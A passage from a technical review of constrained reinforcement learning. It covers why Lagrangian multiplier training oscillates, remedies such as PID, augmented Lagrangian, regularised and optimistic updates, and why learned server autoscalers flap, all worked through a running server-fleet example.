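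By the same formula, the learner needs about 280 trials to recognise that 10% exceeds a 4% limit, but 10,000 to recognise that 5% does. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the distance from the limit, so a small violation can persist much longer than a large one, though it does less harm per step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), which analyses limits that apply at every step, uses the same inverse square in a special case to measure the difficulty of an unsafe action.

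The opposite approach is to build in caution. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses both loosening the limit used in planning when small violations are acceptable and tightening it when they are not. If the learner in the example required a recorded lateness of 3% or less, each of the ten policies would have about a 2% chance of passing, and the chance that any passed would fall to just under one in five. The extra margin would raise the bill for the best mixture from 4.6 to 4.7. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* also builds in caution, by training two networks to predict future violations and using the higher prediction. An operator can also test the chosen policy again on new data, since luck in the first test won't help it in the second.

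### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Jiang and colleagues blame some violations on methods that turn a limit on a whole run into limits on individual decisions, which requires estimating costs. They add the cost already incurred to the state, since it needs no estimate. In the server example, the monthly allowance is 120 percentage-point days (30 days at 4%), and each day with four servers uses 10 of them.

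The reward is unchanged while the total cost is within the budget. The step that exceeds the budget incurs a penalty of λ times the total cost so far, and each later step incurs λ times its own cost. A run that exceeds the budget therefore loses λ times its total cost. Jiang and colleagues also scale up later penalties to cancel the discount factor, so that postponing a violation doesn't reduce the penalty.

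They prove that an infinite λ keeps every run within the budget. To keep the probability of a violation at or below α, it is enough that

λ ≥ (best unconstrained return − best return that never exceeds the budget) / (α × budget).

In the server example, the two monthly bills are 120 and 138, so for α = 5%, λ = 18 / (0.05 × 120) = 3. This is 30 times the ordinary constrained problem's multiplier of 0.1 per percentage point. A smaller λ may also work. In their deep-learning algorithms, Jiang and colleagues start with a chosen penalty and reduce it by 5% whenever the highest total cost in recent episodes is within the budget, until it reaches a set minimum.

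A controller that sees its remaining budget can also choose when to be late. Suppose it keeps 60 of its 120 units in reserve in case demand surges. If no surge has come by the end of day 24, the reserve will soon expire, because unused allowance doesn't carry over to the next month. The cheapest plan is then to run four servers for the last six days, which uses exactly 60 units. In every quiet month, customers therefore get six days of bad service even though nothing has gone wrong. Even an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget doesn't prevent this, because the controller never exceeds it.

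Carrying the allowance forward removes the monthly deadline but lets the controller build up a surplus that excuses later violations. Yu and colleagues let their running total of violations fall below zero when the controller does better than its limit, so the controller isn't penalized until it has used up the surplus. After a year of running five servers, a controller could run four for 243 days without a penalty. Their guarantee also uses a signed total, so it allows good periods to offset bad ones. The step-by-step penalties that Jeong and colleagues tested use a running total that can't fall below zero, so the controller can't save up a surplus.

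In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, one multiplier-trained controller that could see its remaining budgets used up handovers too fast over the first 8,000 of 10,000 time slots. Its average returned close to the permitted rate only near the end, with a filter blocking actions that would exceed the budget. The experiments don't show the predicted rush at the end. The multipliers stayed fixed within each run, so the penalty for a handover was the same early or late, and its timing depended on other parts of the training.

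Controllers that were shown their budgets didn't always keep to them, either. With the filter switched off, every learned method broke an energy or handover budget in at least 96% of runs. The default network had 23 budgets, so each one could have been broken much less often. If each budget were broken independently in 13% of runs, about 96% of runs would break at least one.

An operator worried about end-of-month behaviour can apply the limit to every run of 30 consecutive days, so that the allowance never expires all at once. The controller then needs a record of recent days in its state, because yesterday's lateness will count towards the limit for longer than lateness from four weeks ago.

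### A test that neither side trained for

Existing comparisons between weights and constraints mostly evaluate controllers on the same quantities they were trained on. Roy and colleagues did this in a video game, and Sun and colleagues did it in power-plant simulations. Such tests can show which method complies more reliably, but not whether complying made something unmeasured worse.

A better experiment would train some controllers under a range of weights and others under a range of limits, with the same task, algorithm and amount of computing. The task should include a loophole, such as permission to refuse requests. The researcher would then take controllers with similar bills and recorded lateness and compare them on measures that neither the reward nor the constraint included, such as refusals, lateness on the worst day and how the worst-served customer was treated. Repeating the experiment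 without permission to refuse would separate damage caused by the loophole from damage caused by averaging.

If the constrained controllers did less hidden damage at the same recorded lateness, advocates of constraints would have evidence that a limit weakens exploitation. If both groups did equal damage, the benefit of a constraint would be that designers can set the service level without searching for weights. The result could also depend on the measure. For example, constraints could lead to fewer refusals but worse service on the worst day.

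## Why training with multipliers oscillates, and whether it can be cured

That experiment requires choosing a policy to test, but training with a multiplier often doesn't settle on one. The best policy can jump from one extreme to the other as the multiplier changes. Even when the policy changes smoothly, the multiplier adjusts after a delay, so lateness swings above and below the limit.

### Tracing the updates

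With a step size of 30, the multiplier in the server example eventually repeats a cycle of five updates. The table traces one cycle, starting when the multiplier first passes 10, for the case where training finds the best policy for the current multiplier before every update. Running four servers raises the multiplier by 0.06 times the step size, and running five lowers it by 0.04 times the step size.

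| Update | Multiplier | Best policy | Late requests | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.8 | Five servers | 0% | −1.2 |
| 8 | 9.6 | Four servers | 10% | +1.8 |
| 9 | 11.4 | Five servers | 0% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 10.2 | Five servers | 0% | −1.2 |
| 11 | 9.0 | Four servers | 10% | +1.8 |

The multiplier then returns to 10.8. Its rises and falls cancel only if four servers run in 40% of updates, so lateness averages exactly 4% even though no single policy produces that rate.

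A smaller step size doesn't change this. With a step size of 3, the multiplier stays between about 9.9 and 10.2 once it has reached 10, but every policy is still one of the same two. The multiplier also takes 56 updates to reach 10 instead of six, and 10% of requests are late during that time.

### The average policy and the last one

Many convergence proofs for multiplier methods apply to the average of all the policies from training, and in the server example this average is very good. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why the average is hard to use. The operator has to store every policy and repeatedly draw one at random, and the limit holds only on average over those draws. If the operator drew one policy and kept it, there would be a 40% chance that 10% of customers' requests would be late from then on. Averaging the weights of the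 stored neural networks doesn't help, because the resulting network may behave unlike any of them.

Engineers therefore usually deploy the last iterate, the policy they have when training stops. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a good average can hide large swings in the individual policies. It adds that a proof of eventual convergence is little help without a rate, since the policy could still oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before it settles. An operator needs a bound on how far the last policy can be from the best policy that satisfies the constraints after a given number of updates.

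### Oscillation when the policy changes gradually

A neural network can oscillate even though it changes only a little at each update instead of jumping to the best policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988.

Let x be the share of periods in which the server controller runs four servers. Raising x saves 1 per unit on the bill and adds 0.1λ to the penalty. If training moves x in the direction that improves the penalised reward, at a speed set by a, then

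rate of change of x = a(1 − 0.1λ)

rate of change of λ = η(0.1x − 0.04).

An increase of 1 in λ lowers the first rate by 0.1a. The acceleration of x is therefore −0.1a times the rate of change of λ, which gives

acceleration of x = −0.01aη(x − 0.4).

A weight on a frictionless spring obeys the same equation. The further x is from 0.4, the harder the system pulls it back, but x is still moving when it reaches 0.4, so it overshoots. With a = 0.01, η = 30, a starting multiplier of 0 and a starting policy exactly at the limit, one full cycle takes about 115 updates. Lateness moves between 2.2% and 5.8%, and the multiplier between 0 and 20, without settling.

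The multiplier is always a quarter of a cycle behind the violation. It rises as long as lateness is above 4%, so it reaches its peak of 20 just as lateness returns to 4%. The penalty is then strongest even though the controller is meeting the limit, so lateness keeps falling, to 2.2%. Control engineers call this kind of rule integral control, because its output is proportional to the sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues recorded the same quarter-cycle delay while training a simulated four-legged robot.

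The general equation includes a term for friction. If f is the quantity to minimise, such as the bill, and g is the violation, then for a = 1 the policy's parameters x obey

x″ + A x′ + η g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

Here x′ and x″ are the speed and acceleration of x, ∇g is the slope of g, and ∇² is curvature. Platt and Barr showed that training converges to a policy that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning it slows movement in every direction. In the server example, the bill and the lateness are both straight lines in x, so A is zero. A larger fleet may have some friction, because each extra server usually prevents fewer late requests than the one before, which bends the lateness curve.

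### Adding friction to the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues create friction by changing how the multiplier responds. Their rule comes from PID control, a standard method in industry, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Apart from a floor at zero,

λ = K_P × current violation + K_I × sum of past violations + K_D × latest increase in cost,

where "cost" means the limited quantity. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary update with K_I as the step size.

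The proportional term makes λ change with the violation's own rate of change, which is 0.1 times the speed of x. The server equation becomes

acceleration of x = −0.01aK_P × speed of x − 0.01aK_I(x − 0.4).

The proportional term always opposes the movement, so it acts as friction. In the general equation, it adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to A, which is a positive semidefinite matrix. With K_I at 30 and K_P at 100, the term adds 6 to the multiplier when 10% of requests are late and subtracts 4 when none are. Each full swing is then about 56% as large as the one before. The final policy doesn't change, because the proportional term is zero when lateness is at the limit.

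The sum of past violations is still necessary. The server controller needs a multiplier of 10 to stay at the limit, and a proportional term alone would give it a multiplier of 0 there. With K_P at 1,000 and no sum, lateness would settle at 5%, where the violation is just large enough to produce a multiplier of 10.

The derivative term responds to the direction of change, so if lateness rises from 2% to 3%, the multiplier can go up before the controller has broken the 4% limit. Stooke and colleagues count only increases, so the term never slows a fall in cost. They warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. In their experiments, they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms because cost estimates are noisy.

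All of this assumes the policy moves gradually. If training finds the best policy after every update, as in the table, the server controller still jumps between four and five servers, because one of those two is best for any fixed multiplier except 10.

### Results on simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' collection of robot tasks. In most of the tasks, the ordinary update produced swings or overshoot that settled slowly. In one of the harder tasks, a proportional gain of 1 damped the swings at each of four cost limits and kept the reward high.

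They also varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four training runs per setting. They added up all violations during training without letting good episodes offset bad ones. The proportional term lowered this total across a wide range of integral gains below 0.1. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated.

Raising the integral gain also shrank the swings, as the spring model predicts. In that model, quadrupling η halves both the length of a swing and the overshoot that follows a starting multiplier of zero. At a gain of 0.1, though, the multiplier swung so violently that the robot ended up with a lower return. The proportional term allowed a more moderate integral gain, so the multiplier stayed steadier and the robot could keep improving at its main task with every update.

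The gains also depend on the units of the reward. If the operator records the bill in cents instead of dollars, the correct multiplier becomes 100 times larger, and every gain has to grow by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost's effect on each policy update so that reward and cost have equal influence at a multiplier of 1. With this rescaling, training on a simple navigation task was almost identical whether they multiplied the reward by 0.1, 1 or 10.

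### Making the best policy change smoothly

Changing what the policy optimises can also stop the jumps. The augmented Lagrangian method subtracts c/2 times the squared violation from the Lagrangian. This quadratic penalty rises steeply on both sides of the limit, so a mixture can be better than either extreme.

In the server example with c = 100, the best policy for a multiplier λ makes the share of late requests exceed the limit by (10 − λ)/100, as long as this is at most 0.06. At λ = 10, the only best policy makes exactly 4% of requests late. If the multiplier starts at zero and the step size is 30, the first three policies still run four servers all the time. The fourth makes 8.6% of requests late, and the excess over the limit then shrinks by 30% with each update. Ten updates later, 4.13% of requests are late.

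This best policy is harder to find with ordinary reinforcement learning because the penalty depends on average lateness rather than on any single step. A learner that improves through small updates can use λ plus c times the latest violation as its multiplier for the next update, which has the same form as Stooke and colleagues' proportional term. They note that the quadratic penalty also adds a term that depends on the curvature of the constraint, and this term could reduce the friction.

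Regularisation smooths the policy by adding a small reward for randomness, τ times the policy's entropy. In the server example, the best policy then runs four servers with probability

x = 1 / (1 + e^{−(1 − 0.1λ)/τ}).

With τ = 0.1, this probability is 50% at a multiplier of 10 and 40% at about 10.4. The policy shifts gradually as the multiplier passes 10, and training with a step size of 30 converges to the right mixture. With τ = 0.01, the probability changes so sharply that the same step size causes lasting swings, and the step size has to be below about 8 to prevent them. Less artificial randomness therefore requires smaller steps. In a system with many states, the bonus also gives some probability to plainly bad actions.

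Ding and colleagues' regularised method also pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at each update. This steadies the multiplier but loosens the constraint, because the multiplier stops moving only when a small violation balances the pull. In the server example, a pull of 0.001 times the multiplier would leave lateness at about 5%. Ding and colleagues suggest training against a slightly stricter limit so that the last policy meets the real limit.

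### Guarantees for the last policy

Ding and colleagues proved that their regularised method brings the last policy within ε of both the best reward and the limit after a number of updates that grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold could take a million times as many updates. The bound covers the worst case, so training may be much faster in practice.

Their optimistic method has a faster guaranteed rate of convergence. It first moves both the policy and the multiplier a trial step using the previous gradient, which shows how a small change would affect the penalised reward. It then computes the gradient at the trial point and uses it for the real step. Ignoring the floor at zero, the multiplier changes by η × (2 × current violation − previous violation). If lateness falls from 8% to 6%, the violation falls from 4 points to 2, and the multiplier doesn't change (2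 × 2 − 4 = 0). The ordinary update would have raised it and added to the overshoot. The multiplier's update is the same as Stooke and colleagues' rule with equal proportional and integral gains, but the optimistic method also changes the policy's update in the same way.

The number of updates now grows only with the square of the logarithm of 1/ε. But the rate depends on problem-specific constants, and the proof requires that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that training can start in any state. A depot simulator would need to start some runs from each possible backlog, including rare ones.

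Ding and colleagues compared the regularised and optimistic methods with an ordinary multiplier method and PID in a small computational experiment. The ordinary method kept oscillating, and its last policy broke the constraint. Regularisation damped the early swings but slightly reduced the reward. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and got the highest reward. PID hardly oscillated either, but they describe its reward as "highly sub-optimal", which shows that training can be smooth and still produce a poor policy. They used the same step size for every method, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-tuned PID rule could achieve.

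Lu and colleagues remove the requirement that training can start in any state. They first analyse dual descent, which alternates between nearly solving a regularised problem for the current multiplier and changing the multiplier slightly. This needs roughly 1/ε² policy updates for the last policy to be ε-accurate. Because solving a full training problem after every change is cumbersome, they also analyse a version with only one policy update per change. One update is enough to track the best policy because regularisation ensures that a small change in the multiplier moves that policy only slightly. After a careful start, this version needs roughly 1/ε^3.5 updates, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many.

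Lu and colleagues' first experiment closely resembles the server example. A controller chooses between two actions, and the best policy takes one of them 30% of the time. Over 1,000 iterations, an ordinary multiplier method kept oscillating while their method converged. On two grid worlds with 21 and 25 states, their method also reached the best compliant policy faster than five earlier methods designed to make the last policy converge. The comparison seems fair on tuning, since they tried 75 combinations of settings for two of the earlier methods and only four for their own. But training could start in any state of either grid, so the experiments don't test whether the method works when some states are hard to reach. They leave large control tasks to future work.

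### Estimating disturbances

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* traces oscillation to changes that the multiplier rule doesn't account for, such as shifts in the policy and noise in the cost estimates. Its remedy is active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats all these influences as one unknown disturbance. A small calculation that runs alongside training, called an observer, estimates the disturbance from the difference between the observed change in cost and the change that the multiplier should have caused. The method then adjusts the next multiplier to compensate.

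The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current level and falls smoothly toward the limit. In the server example, the target would start at 10% late and approach 4%. At a speed setting of 0.1 per update, it would be about 8.4% after ten updates and 4.2% after fifty. This prevents a large initial violation from building up an excessive multiplier. But it allows more than 4% of requests to be late in the meantime, which matters if the controller is learning on real customers.

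*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* shows that PID is a special case of its rule. Its formulas also imply that the two rules have the same form once the target has reached the limit, with the three PID gains calculated from three other settings. The method therefore mainly adds the moving target and a way of choosing gains. The paper gives a minimum observer speed that guarantees stability, but calculating it requires bounds on how strongly the disturbance depends on the cost. An engineer would usually have to guess these bounds.

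In the best cases reported, violation rates fell by 74%, the size of violations by 89% and average costs by 67%. These results come from benchmarks in the OmniSafe library, which two of the study's five authors, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, helped to build. Similarly, Achiam helped to create both Safety Gym and the PID method that he and his colleagues tested on it. Familiarity with a benchmark can make tuning easier. This doesn't invalidate the results, but it makes tests by other researchers especially useful.

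### When every state has its own multiplier

Oscillation is worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state, partly because an overshoot in one state spreads to similar ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* gives a second reason: the network may forget the penalty for a dangerous state once the policy learns to avoid it, because recent training data no longer include that state. For example, an autoscaler could learn to prevent long queues, forget the penalty for them after many updates without one, and then let them build up again.

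The study combines a quadratic penalty with a different way of training the network. The usual method adjusts the network's weights in the direction that raises the multipliers of violating states, but because all states share these weights, a state's multiplier may move by much more or less than intended. The new method first calculates a target multiplier for each state by adding a multiple of the state's predicted violation to its old multiplier and replacing any negative result with zero. It then trains the network to reproduce these targets by supervised learning. The study proves that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions and reports better safety and returns than competing methods. It also found that an earlier quadratic-penalty method, designed for a single multiplier, did little to stabilize a multiplier network.

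### An independent comparison

According to the same study, PID often fails to beat the ordinary update in practice. The most direct evidence comes from *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), whose March 2026 version reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Of these, 2,000 used fixed multipliers, with 25 values between 0.1 and 10, to map the trade-off between return and cost in each task. The other 480 compared the ordinary update, PID and the best fixed multiplier from that map, using two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting.

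The table counts results over the 16 combinations of task and limit, using the reported averages. In one combination, no method met the limit.

| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest return among compliant methods |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Ordinary update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID | 9 of 16 | 6 |

No method was best throughout, and the best method for a task often changed with the limit. The ordinary update won five of the eight combinations with the tighter limit, while PID won four of the eight with the looser one. These counts are too small to support a general rule. The largest difference was on PointGoal, where a robot drives to a target while avoiding hazards. With a limit of 10, the ordinary update ended at an average cost of 9.1 and PID at 27.5. PID earned more than three times the return, but by breaking the limit.

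Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term and both other gains at 0.0001, which they describe as the most common choice in practice. The ordinary update had a step size of 0.035, or 350 times the integral gain. PID exceeded the limit on PointGoal by an average of 17.5. If the software applies the formulas as printed, an excess of that size would raise the multiplier by about 0.6 per update under the ordinary rule, but by only 0.00175 through PID's integral term, or about 3 over the roughly 1,750 updates in training. PID may have failed on this task because its multiplier rose too slowly. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, thousands of times larger, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether strong damping works.

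The two studies also used different measures. Stooke and colleagues added up violations over the whole of training, while Spoor and colleagues averaged cost over the last 5%. That period covers nearly 90 updates, so swings within it could cancel out, as they do in the server example, and the average doesn't establish whether the final policy met its limit. Runs with the same settings also varied widely. On one walking task with a limit of 400, the ordinary update had an average cost of 315 with a standard deviation of 191 across runs. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether engineers should train against a stricter limit than the one they need.

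The evidence for PID and disturbance estimation comes from robot simulators, and the experiments on last-policy guarantees used small computational problems. None of these tests involved a working server fleet, depot or power plant. The reactor study by Sun and colleagues comes closer, but it was also a simulation. Spoor and colleagues recommend extending their analysis to benchmarks for operational control.

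An engineer who trains in a simulator may not need the updates to settle. If the policy changes gradually, each swing passes through the limit twice, so a policy saved near one of those points may be almost as good as the best compliant one. The engineer can save policies throughout the last few swings, test them on new simulated demand, and keep the compliant one with the lowest cost. If the policy jumps between extremes, the same search in the server example finds only "always five", which costs 0.4 more per period than the best mixture.

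## Why deployed controllers keep switching

A policy that passes those tests can still change the fleet size every few minutes once it is in service. Alternating between two fleet sizes may be the cheapest way to meet a limit on lateness. Engineers usually treat this flapping as a fault, but they first have to find out whether it is a mistake or the best solution to the problem as stated.

### When switching is the cheapest policy

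In the server example, if changing the fleet size is free, the best mixture runs four servers in 40% of periods and costs 4.6. Suppose instead that each change costs 0.25. All the schedules below keep average lateness at or under 4%.

| Schedule | Changes per period | Cost per period | Longest spell with 10% late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh random draw each period | 0.48 | 4.72 | No fixed limit |
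| Two periods at four, three at five | 0.40 | 4.70 | 2 periods |
| Twenty periods at four, thirty at five | 0.04 | 4.61 | 20 periods |
| Four servers and the small machine, always | 0 | 4.70 | None |
| Always five servers | 0 | 5.00 | None |

A cycle of n periods contains two switches, so its average cost per period is 4.6 + 0.5/n. Longer blocks bring this cost closer to 4.6 but also lengthen the spells of poor service, unless the contract applies the limit to every run of 30 days or to some shorter window.

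The random draw costs more than the five-period timetable without serving customers any better. The linear programme produces it because the state doesn't include the controller's position in the cycle. If it did, the controller could follow the timetable and save 0.02 per period.

The small machine never switches and makes 4% of requests late in every period. It costs the same as the five-period timetable when the charge per change is 0.25, and less when the charge is higher. Always running five servers costs less than the timetable only if the charge is above 1, so at moderate charges some switching is better than keeping five servers all the time.

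### A controller designed to switch

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make switching part of the design. In the monitoring task described earlier, the robot must spend a third of its time at each of two sites, and it receives a reward of 1 for each step at its base. If both sites give less than 1 per step, the best policy is to return to the base at every opportunity and spend half the time there, which leaves too little time for the two sites. If one site gives more than 1 and more than the other site, the robot goes there and never leaves. If the base and both sites all give 1, every policy earns the same total reward.

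The controller keeps updating its multipliers after deployment and meets the requirements by switching between extremes. It follows the policy for its current multipliers for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch, and then updates them. In a test with ten-step epochs, the probability of staying at a site jumped between 0 and 1. Neither value met the requirement, but the average over time was one third.

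The guarantee for this method needs three assumptions. Some policy must meet every limit with room to spare, each step's result must lie within a distance B of its threshold, and the results of an epoch must be an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability one, and that the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

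η × B² / 2,

where η is the step size. In the server example, lateness is never more than 0.06 from the limit, so with η = 30 the bill can exceed 4.6 by at most 0.054. In fact it doesn't exceed it at all.

That calculation leaves out the cost of changing the fleet. With one period per epoch, the controller repeats the cycle from the previous section: five servers, four, five, five, four. It changes the fleet four times every five periods, so at 0.25 per change the bill is 4.80, more than with random draws. A smaller step size brings the guaranteed bill closer to 4.6 but doesn't reduce the switching. Once the multiplier has reached 10, a single period with four servers always lifts it back above 10, so the controller never runs four servers twice in a row. Epochs of ten periods would cut the bill to 4.62, but service would be poor for ten periods at a time.

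Adding the charge to the reward barely helps either, because each policy is trained as if its multiplier will never change. A one-time charge of 0.25 is trivial compared with the benefit of keeping the new fleet indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, the charge prevents switching only while the multiplier is between 9.975 and 10.025. At η = 30, every update moves the multiplier by at least 1.2, so it cannot stay in that range.

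Very small steps also delay the controller's response to rising demand. When demand is low enough for four servers to handle every request on time, the multiplier falls towards zero. When demand returns, the controller runs four servers until the multiplier climbs back to 10, which takes longer with smaller steps.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested a larger monitoring task, with four areas that needed between 5% and 20% of the robot's time. All 100 simulated runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. An operator could instead leave ordinary multiplier training running on the live system, but the policy would then have to relearn its behaviour at each switch. In the paper's three-location example, the policy changed about 8,000 training runs after the multiplier crossed the critical value, so the requirement went unmet for longer.

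### Reacting before earlier orders take effect

Other controllers switch for no benefit, and delay is a common cause. Suppose demand rises so that a service needs six servers instead of four, then stays constant. In each period, an autoscaler orders the difference between six and the number running. Orders to add or remove servers take two periods to take effect. The table compares the results when the autoscaler ignores orders still in progress and when it counts them.

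| Period | Running (ignoring) | Order (ignoring) | Running (counting) | Order (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +2 | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | +2 | 6 | 0 |

The first autoscaler orders two more servers in period 2 because the two it already ordered haven't started yet. It then removes too many for the same reason, and the cycle repeats every six periods. With a delay of three periods, the swings would grow until they reached the limits on fleet size.

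A learned controller also needs information about pending orders. If its state contains only the demand and the number of running servers, it receives the same input in periods 1 and 2, although the right orders are +2 and 0. Training cannot produce a policy that chooses correctly in both. The engineer has to add pending orders to the state or give the controller enough recent history to infer them.

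Whether the delay matters depends on how often the controller acts. *PerfEnforce* (Ortiz, Lee and colleagues, 2016), a study of database clusters on Amazon's cloud, measured about 17 seconds to launch a virtual machine and 27 seconds to turn one off. An autoscaler that acts every 15 seconds would make another decision before either change was complete. The controller in *Learning to Remember* acts only once a minute, and its service runs in containers, lightweight packages for which the study cites an average start-up time of 259 milliseconds. A new copy is therefore normally ready long before the next decision.

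### Near-ties and extreme commands

Noise can cause flapping when two actions are almost equally good. Suppose the weight on lateness in the server example is 10.2, so that five servers score −5 and four score −5.02. The controller makes a new estimate of the difference in each period, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.2. It then picks the worse fleet 46% of the time and changes fleet size in about half of all periods. The wrong choices lower the score by only 0.01 per period on average, but the changes lower it by 0.12, because each one carries a penalty of 0.25.

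Training with a constraint produces such ties, because the two fleets score exactly the same at the correct multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be widespread, because the best policy under a constraint is often random, and a random policy can be optimal at the correct multiplier only if a deterministic policy scores the same.

A near-tie does more damage when the controller jumps between extremes. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use optimal control theory to explain why learned controllers often do. Let the action a range from −1, removing capacity at full speed, to 1, adding it at full speed, and suppose its effect on the system is proportional to a. If m is the future benefit per unit of a in the current state, the best action maximises

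m × a − c(a),

where c(a) is the charge for acting.

| Charge for acting | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if m is positive, −1 if m is negative |
| Size of a | 1 if m is above 1, −1 if m is below −1, otherwise 0 |
| Square of a | m/2, kept between −1 and 1 |

Without a penalty on actions, even a tiny benefit justifies the largest possible action, so a measurement error that flips the sign of m switches the controller from full expansion to full contraction. When m is exactly zero, all actions are equally good. In continuous time, a controller restricted to the two extremes might then have to switch infinitely often to hold the system in place, which control engineers call chattering. A controller that acts at fixed intervals can still reverse itself at every step.

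Seyde and colleagues restricted four learning algorithms, which normally choose actions from a continuous range, to the two extremes of that range. On most of the simulated robot tasks, the restricted versions did about as well as the originals. The unrestricted controllers often chose extreme actions anyway, particularly on tasks with no penalty for acting. This behaviour scored well under the reward as written, which left out the wear and energy use that would matter on a real machine.

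Learned switching isn't always a good way to maximize even the reward as written. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues built a one-dimensional task with no noise or complicated dynamics in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The controller sees its distance from a goal and should move by exactly that amount. The trained controllers instead learned something close to an on-off rule and oscillated around the goal. The researchers suggest that the oscillation appeared early in training and that the algorithms couldn't escape it.

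An engineer can separate these causes by running the controller in a simulator with constant demand. If the switching stops when new servers start instantly, the cause is delay. If it stops when the measurements are exact, the controller is probably near a tie. If it continues in both tests and average lateness is close to its limit, the controller may be mixing two fleets to meet that limit. If it continues but average lateness is not close to the limit, training has probably produced a poor policy.

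### Charging for changes

When changes have a real cost, the simplest remedy is to include it in the reward. Ortiz and colleagues found that a machine takes 27 seconds to turn off and about 10 seconds to turn back on. If the provider bills for this time, turning a server off and on again wastes about 37 seconds. With one-minute periods and a server cost of 1 per period, each of the two changes costs about 0.31, close to the 0.25 assumed above. Late or failed requests during the change would add to this cost.

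The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. The table of best actions shows that a penalty proportional to the size of a change creates a range in which the controller does nothing, but outside that range it still acts at full speed. A squared penalty makes reversals smaller, but the controller keeps making small adjustments. For a fleet, a penalty per server suits start-up overhead, and a penalty that rises faster than the number of servers suits changes that disrupt the whole service.

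*Learning to Remember* uses a penalty of the second kind. It penalizes each added or removed replica by 0.1 if the total change is at most two replicas and by 0.5 if it is larger, then multiplies the result by a stability weight of 0.08. Adding six replicas at once therefore reduces the reward by 0.24, while adding them two at a time reduces it by 0.048 in total. But the reward is at least 0.275 lower for an interval whose average response time exceeds 50 milliseconds than for one just within that limit, so the controller still gains by adding all six at once if this prevents even one such interval.

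*Learning to Remember* measures churn, the total number of replicas added and removed over 1,000 one-minute steps. The proposed controller averaged 929, compared with 97 for Kubernetes' standard autoscaler and 52 for a simpler learned controller. But the simpler controller kept average response time within 50 milliseconds in only about half of the intervals. The paper concludes that churn alone isn't a reliable measure of stability, since a controller can score well by failing to respond. The ablations changed the controller's memory and one of its control settings but not the stability penalty, so they don't show how much switching the penalty prevented.

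A switching charge set above the real cost can also keep a controller from responding to a surge. Suppose a fifth server would save 1 per period during a surge by reducing late requests, and turning it on and off really costs 0.5. Over a three-period surge, using the server gives a net saving of 2.5. If the engineer sets the charge at 2 per change to stop flapping, the charge for turning the server on and off is 4, which exceeds the saving of 3. The controller therefore leaves the server off, and one request in ten is late for all three periods.

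Operators can also reduce the delay that each change causes. Ortiz and colleagues ran database queries that often needed a different cluster size from the query before, so their system never settled on one size. Moving data between machines at each change would have made the user wait, so the team stored copies of selected pieces of the data in advance. Any permitted cluster size could then start the next query without delay, which made frequent switching sensible as long as the necessary machines were already running.

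### Dead bands, waiting periods and lazy provisioning

A dead band is a range of readings in which the controller makes no change. *Learning to Remember* set Kubernetes' standard autoscaler to aim for 50% processor use with a tolerance of a tenth of that target, so it did not resize the fleet when use was between 45% and 55%.

The gap between the thresholds for adding and removing capacity must be wider than the effect of a single change. *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* uses a baseline threshold rule that adds a replica above 70% processor use and removes one below 40%. If one replica is 75% busy, adding a second lowers the load on each to 37.5%, so the rule removes it again and the cycle repeats. If two replicas are each 71% busy, adding a third lowers the load only to 47%, so the rule keeps it. Thresholds that are safe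 for a large fleet can therefore cause flapping in a very small one.

Kubernetes also has a stabilisation window, which delays removals. When shrinking the fleet, the autoscaler goes no lower than the largest size it calculated during the window, so a short dip in load doesn't remove servers needed for the next burst. The drawback is that servers sit idle after a lasting fall in demand. A similar delay on additions would slow requests at the start of a surge.

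*Learning to Remember* used a 30-second window. It says mandatory waiting periods are partly why the standard autoscaler responded slowly to surges, but the only waiting period it lists applies to removals. That waiting period could have hurt service only indirectly, so the results provide little evidence about whether waiting periods cause missed surges.

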